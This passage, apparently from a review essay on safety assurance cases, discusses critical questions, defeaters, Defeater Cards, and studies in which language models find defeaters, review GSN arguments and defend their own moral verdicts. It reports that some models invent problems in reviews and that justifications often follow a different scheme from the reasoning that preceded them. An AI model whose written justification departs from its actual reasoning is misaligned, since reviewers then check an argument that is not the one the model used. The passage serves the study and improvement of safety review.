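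If the developer eliminates two of these three doubts, Goodenough and colleagues write the level of confidence as 2|3. They don't treat this as a probability, and it would be a bad one, because a developer could add seven trivial doubts, eliminate all seven and report 9|10, even though the tests still used only steady blood sugar.

Engineers have applied the method to large systems, including the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which prevents unstable particle beams from damaging the machine. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, extracted 61 claims and 103 defeaters (doubts about the claims) from the system's assurance case, or about 1.7 defeaters per claim.

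*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) gives some idea of what practitioners would want from critical questions. Diemert interviewed practitioners and drew up requirements for a way of assessing confidence, including support for reasoning with defeaters, a criterion for when to stop, and a limit on effort. Eliminative argumentation has no obvious stopping point, because somebody can always think of another defeater. A scheme's list of critical questions does provide one, but it depends only on how many questions the author wrote.

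Diemert's own method, Certus, lets reviewers express belief in phrases such as "very high" and calculates how those beliefs combine, taking defeaters into account. He used several analyses and a case study to evaluate how well it handles doubts that somebody has already raised, whereas critical questions are meant to help people raise them.

### GPT-3.5 and 123 known defeaters

Gohar and Lutz tested whether a language model could identify defeaters, which are doubts about a claim. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters. The prompt was open, with no critical questions, examples or background about the system.

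They compared the model's answers with 123 defeaters that people had written, 103 from the collider and 20 for the claim that a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete a mission. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or about 14 per cent. Two researchers judged the matches, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

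The partial matches may make the result look better than it is, because a vague doubt can resemble a precise one without leading an engineer to the same problem. Gohar and Lutz also don't report a false-alarm rate, although they mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints. If the model had offered eight doubts for each of the collider's 61 claims, an analyst would have had 488 to read. Even if 90 had matched known defeaters, the analyst would have had to decide whether each of the other 398 was a valid new doubt, a repetition or nonsense.

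The model produced five plausible new defeaters for the drone. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging repeated interference. The model's example was bird attacks, which do happen.

GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, the collider's protection system monitors a 10 MHz signal. One human analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere might be mistaken for it, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this doubt.

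In the argument, the 10 MHz signal serves as a sign that the beam may continue. Walton's second critical question for arguments from sign is whether some other event would account for the sign, which leads almost directly to the missed defeater. This supports the use of critical questions, but it is a single example chosen after the answer was known. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of prompt and count the hits and false alarms for each.

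GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. A repeat of the study should use unpublished safety cases, because a newer model's training data may include the defeaters for the collider or the drone.

### Four models as judges

Yu and colleagues asked language models to review whole arguments. They rewrote established review criteria as logical predicates, used these to write prompts, and tested four models on GSN assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

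The researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These ratings don't measure how many real flaws a review found, and a review could be coherent and informative while missing the most dangerous error in the argument. The models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to help a developer much. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

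A model that reviews safety arguments should be tested the same way as a human reviewer. Testers would give it arguments with known flaws, with and without critical questions matched to their schemes, and include false alarms in the score. The time the model takes would matter less than the time people spend checking its comments.

### Nine models defend their own reasoning

A protocol from September 2026 does use scheme-matched questions, but it puts them to the model that made the argument. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. The protocol has four steps:

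1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers record the reasoning before it and the justification that goes with it as separate arguments.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main scheme in each argument and rewrites its critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient.

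The models mostly answered well, failing on at least one criterion in 18.2 per cent of the 6,778 scored cases. Two models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures: Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed in 54.8 per cent of its cases, and Llama 3.3, which failed in 50.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0 per cent. The most common fault was too little support for the conclusion, and almost no answers were irrelevant. The weaker answers contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps".

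The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether an answer had failed, and people resolved the disagreements. If each judge failed about 18 per cent of the answers, they would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own answers, but GPT-5.4 failed them for insufficient support at about the same rate as Claude did.

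On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, the models' justifications used a different scheme from their earlier reasoning. This is a problem for any review based on critical questions, because reviewers apply the questions to the written argument, which may not be the one that persuaded its author. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was one such unwritten argument.

The study does not show that critical questions expose bad arguments, because it had no comparison group without questions and no deliberately planted flaws. It does show that current models can usually produce a respectable answer to a critical question, so such answers give less reassurance about an argument if a developer uses a model to write them.

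### Defeater Cards

Some researchers have concentrated on recording doubts properly once somebody has raised them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a standard form to meet them. The card asks six things about a defeater:

- **What** does it challenge, and how did it come to light?
- **Why** does it matter, and what does it assume?
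- **Who** raised it, and what expertise did they have?
- **When** does it arise?
- **Where** in the system does it apply?
- **How** will the developer deal with it, and what risk will remain?

These questions are the same for every defeater, whatever scheme the argument follows, so they help reviewers examine a doubt that has already been raised but do less than critical questions to help them find new ones. Gohar and colleagues complain that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and the card requires the author to be more specific.

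The first case study is a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight. The developer claims that it reliably detects nearby aircraft and other airborne hazards by combining radio signals, radar and a camera. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, which makes the drone switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The argument depended on the sensors compensating for one another's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share.

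The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This deals with glare but not with radar clutter or partly hidden objects, which the card also lists as causes. According to the card, some risk of missing an aircraft remains, and the defeater is still open.

The second case study is a DNA circuit, a technology that might one day deliver drugs inside the body. The circuit has to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. In laboratory experiments its timing drifted, partly because of the length of its "toeholds", the short sections where one strand attaches to another. According to the card, the problem appeared consistently with toeholds of 6 to 7 units. The remedy was to use lengths of 5 to 7 units and standardise the input concentrations, and the card lists the defeater as "Mitigated".

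The new range still includes the lengths that caused trouble. The remedy may work anyway, because the concentrations also changed and later tests gave timings within 5 per cent of the prediction. But a reviewer should ask whether those tests included toeholds of 6 and 7 units.

The two case studies show that people can use the card for very different systems. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody knows yet whether reviewers with cards make better decisions. They recommend starting with systems that one team develops and another maintains, where people are most likely to feel the lack of a written explanation.

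### When answers become a formality

The most serious objection to critical questions is that a developer can answer every one without reconsidering anything. For example, a developer can answer "Is the hazard list complete?" with "Yes, an experienced team compiled it", which leaves the argument as weak as before. Gohar and colleagues describe a similar danger called defeater hacking, in which a developer records many minor doubts but leaves out the important ones to make the safety case look thoroughly tested.

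More detailed forms may make this worse. A Defeater Card has about two dozen fields, so the 103 defeaters in the collider's case would require almost 2,500 entries. Software can fill in some of them, such as dates and version numbers, but engineers would have to write most of the rest. Under pressure, they may care more about completing the form than about resolving the doubt.

Language models could make empty answers easier to produce and harder to recognise. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, models under questioning contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cases, though they more often weakened it. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so it is unclear how often the models should have contradicted or abandoned their arguments. But a reviewer who receives a fluent answer to every question has learned little about whether the argument is sound.

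One reply is that even a poor answer is useful if somebody records it. Gohar and colleagues argue that an auditor can learn as much from rejected challenges as from accepted ones. The DNA card supports this, because anyone who compares two of its fields can see that the remedy overlaps with the problem. If the team had recorded only that the defeater was "Mitigated", a later reviewer would have had nothing to question.

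This reply works only if the answer contains something that could turn out to be wrong. A reviewer can compare "lengths of 5 to 7 units" with the test results, but has little to compare with "an experienced team compiled the list". Reviewers should therefore send back answers that omit what the developer checked and found.

Somebody also has to read the recorded answers. Suppose critical questions expose 20 flaws, and the developer repairs eight but gives poor answers about the other 12. If a later reviewer reads half the answers and recognises two-thirds of the poor ones she reads, she will catch four of the remaining flaws. The other eight will stay in the safety case, even though all 20 appear to have been dealt with.

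An organisation can check whether its reviews have become a formality by counting how many answers to critical questions led to a change in the system, the evidence or the argument. If answering 500 questions led to no changes, either the safety case was excellent from the start or the developer was just filling in the form. Planting a few known flaws before the next review would help to show which.
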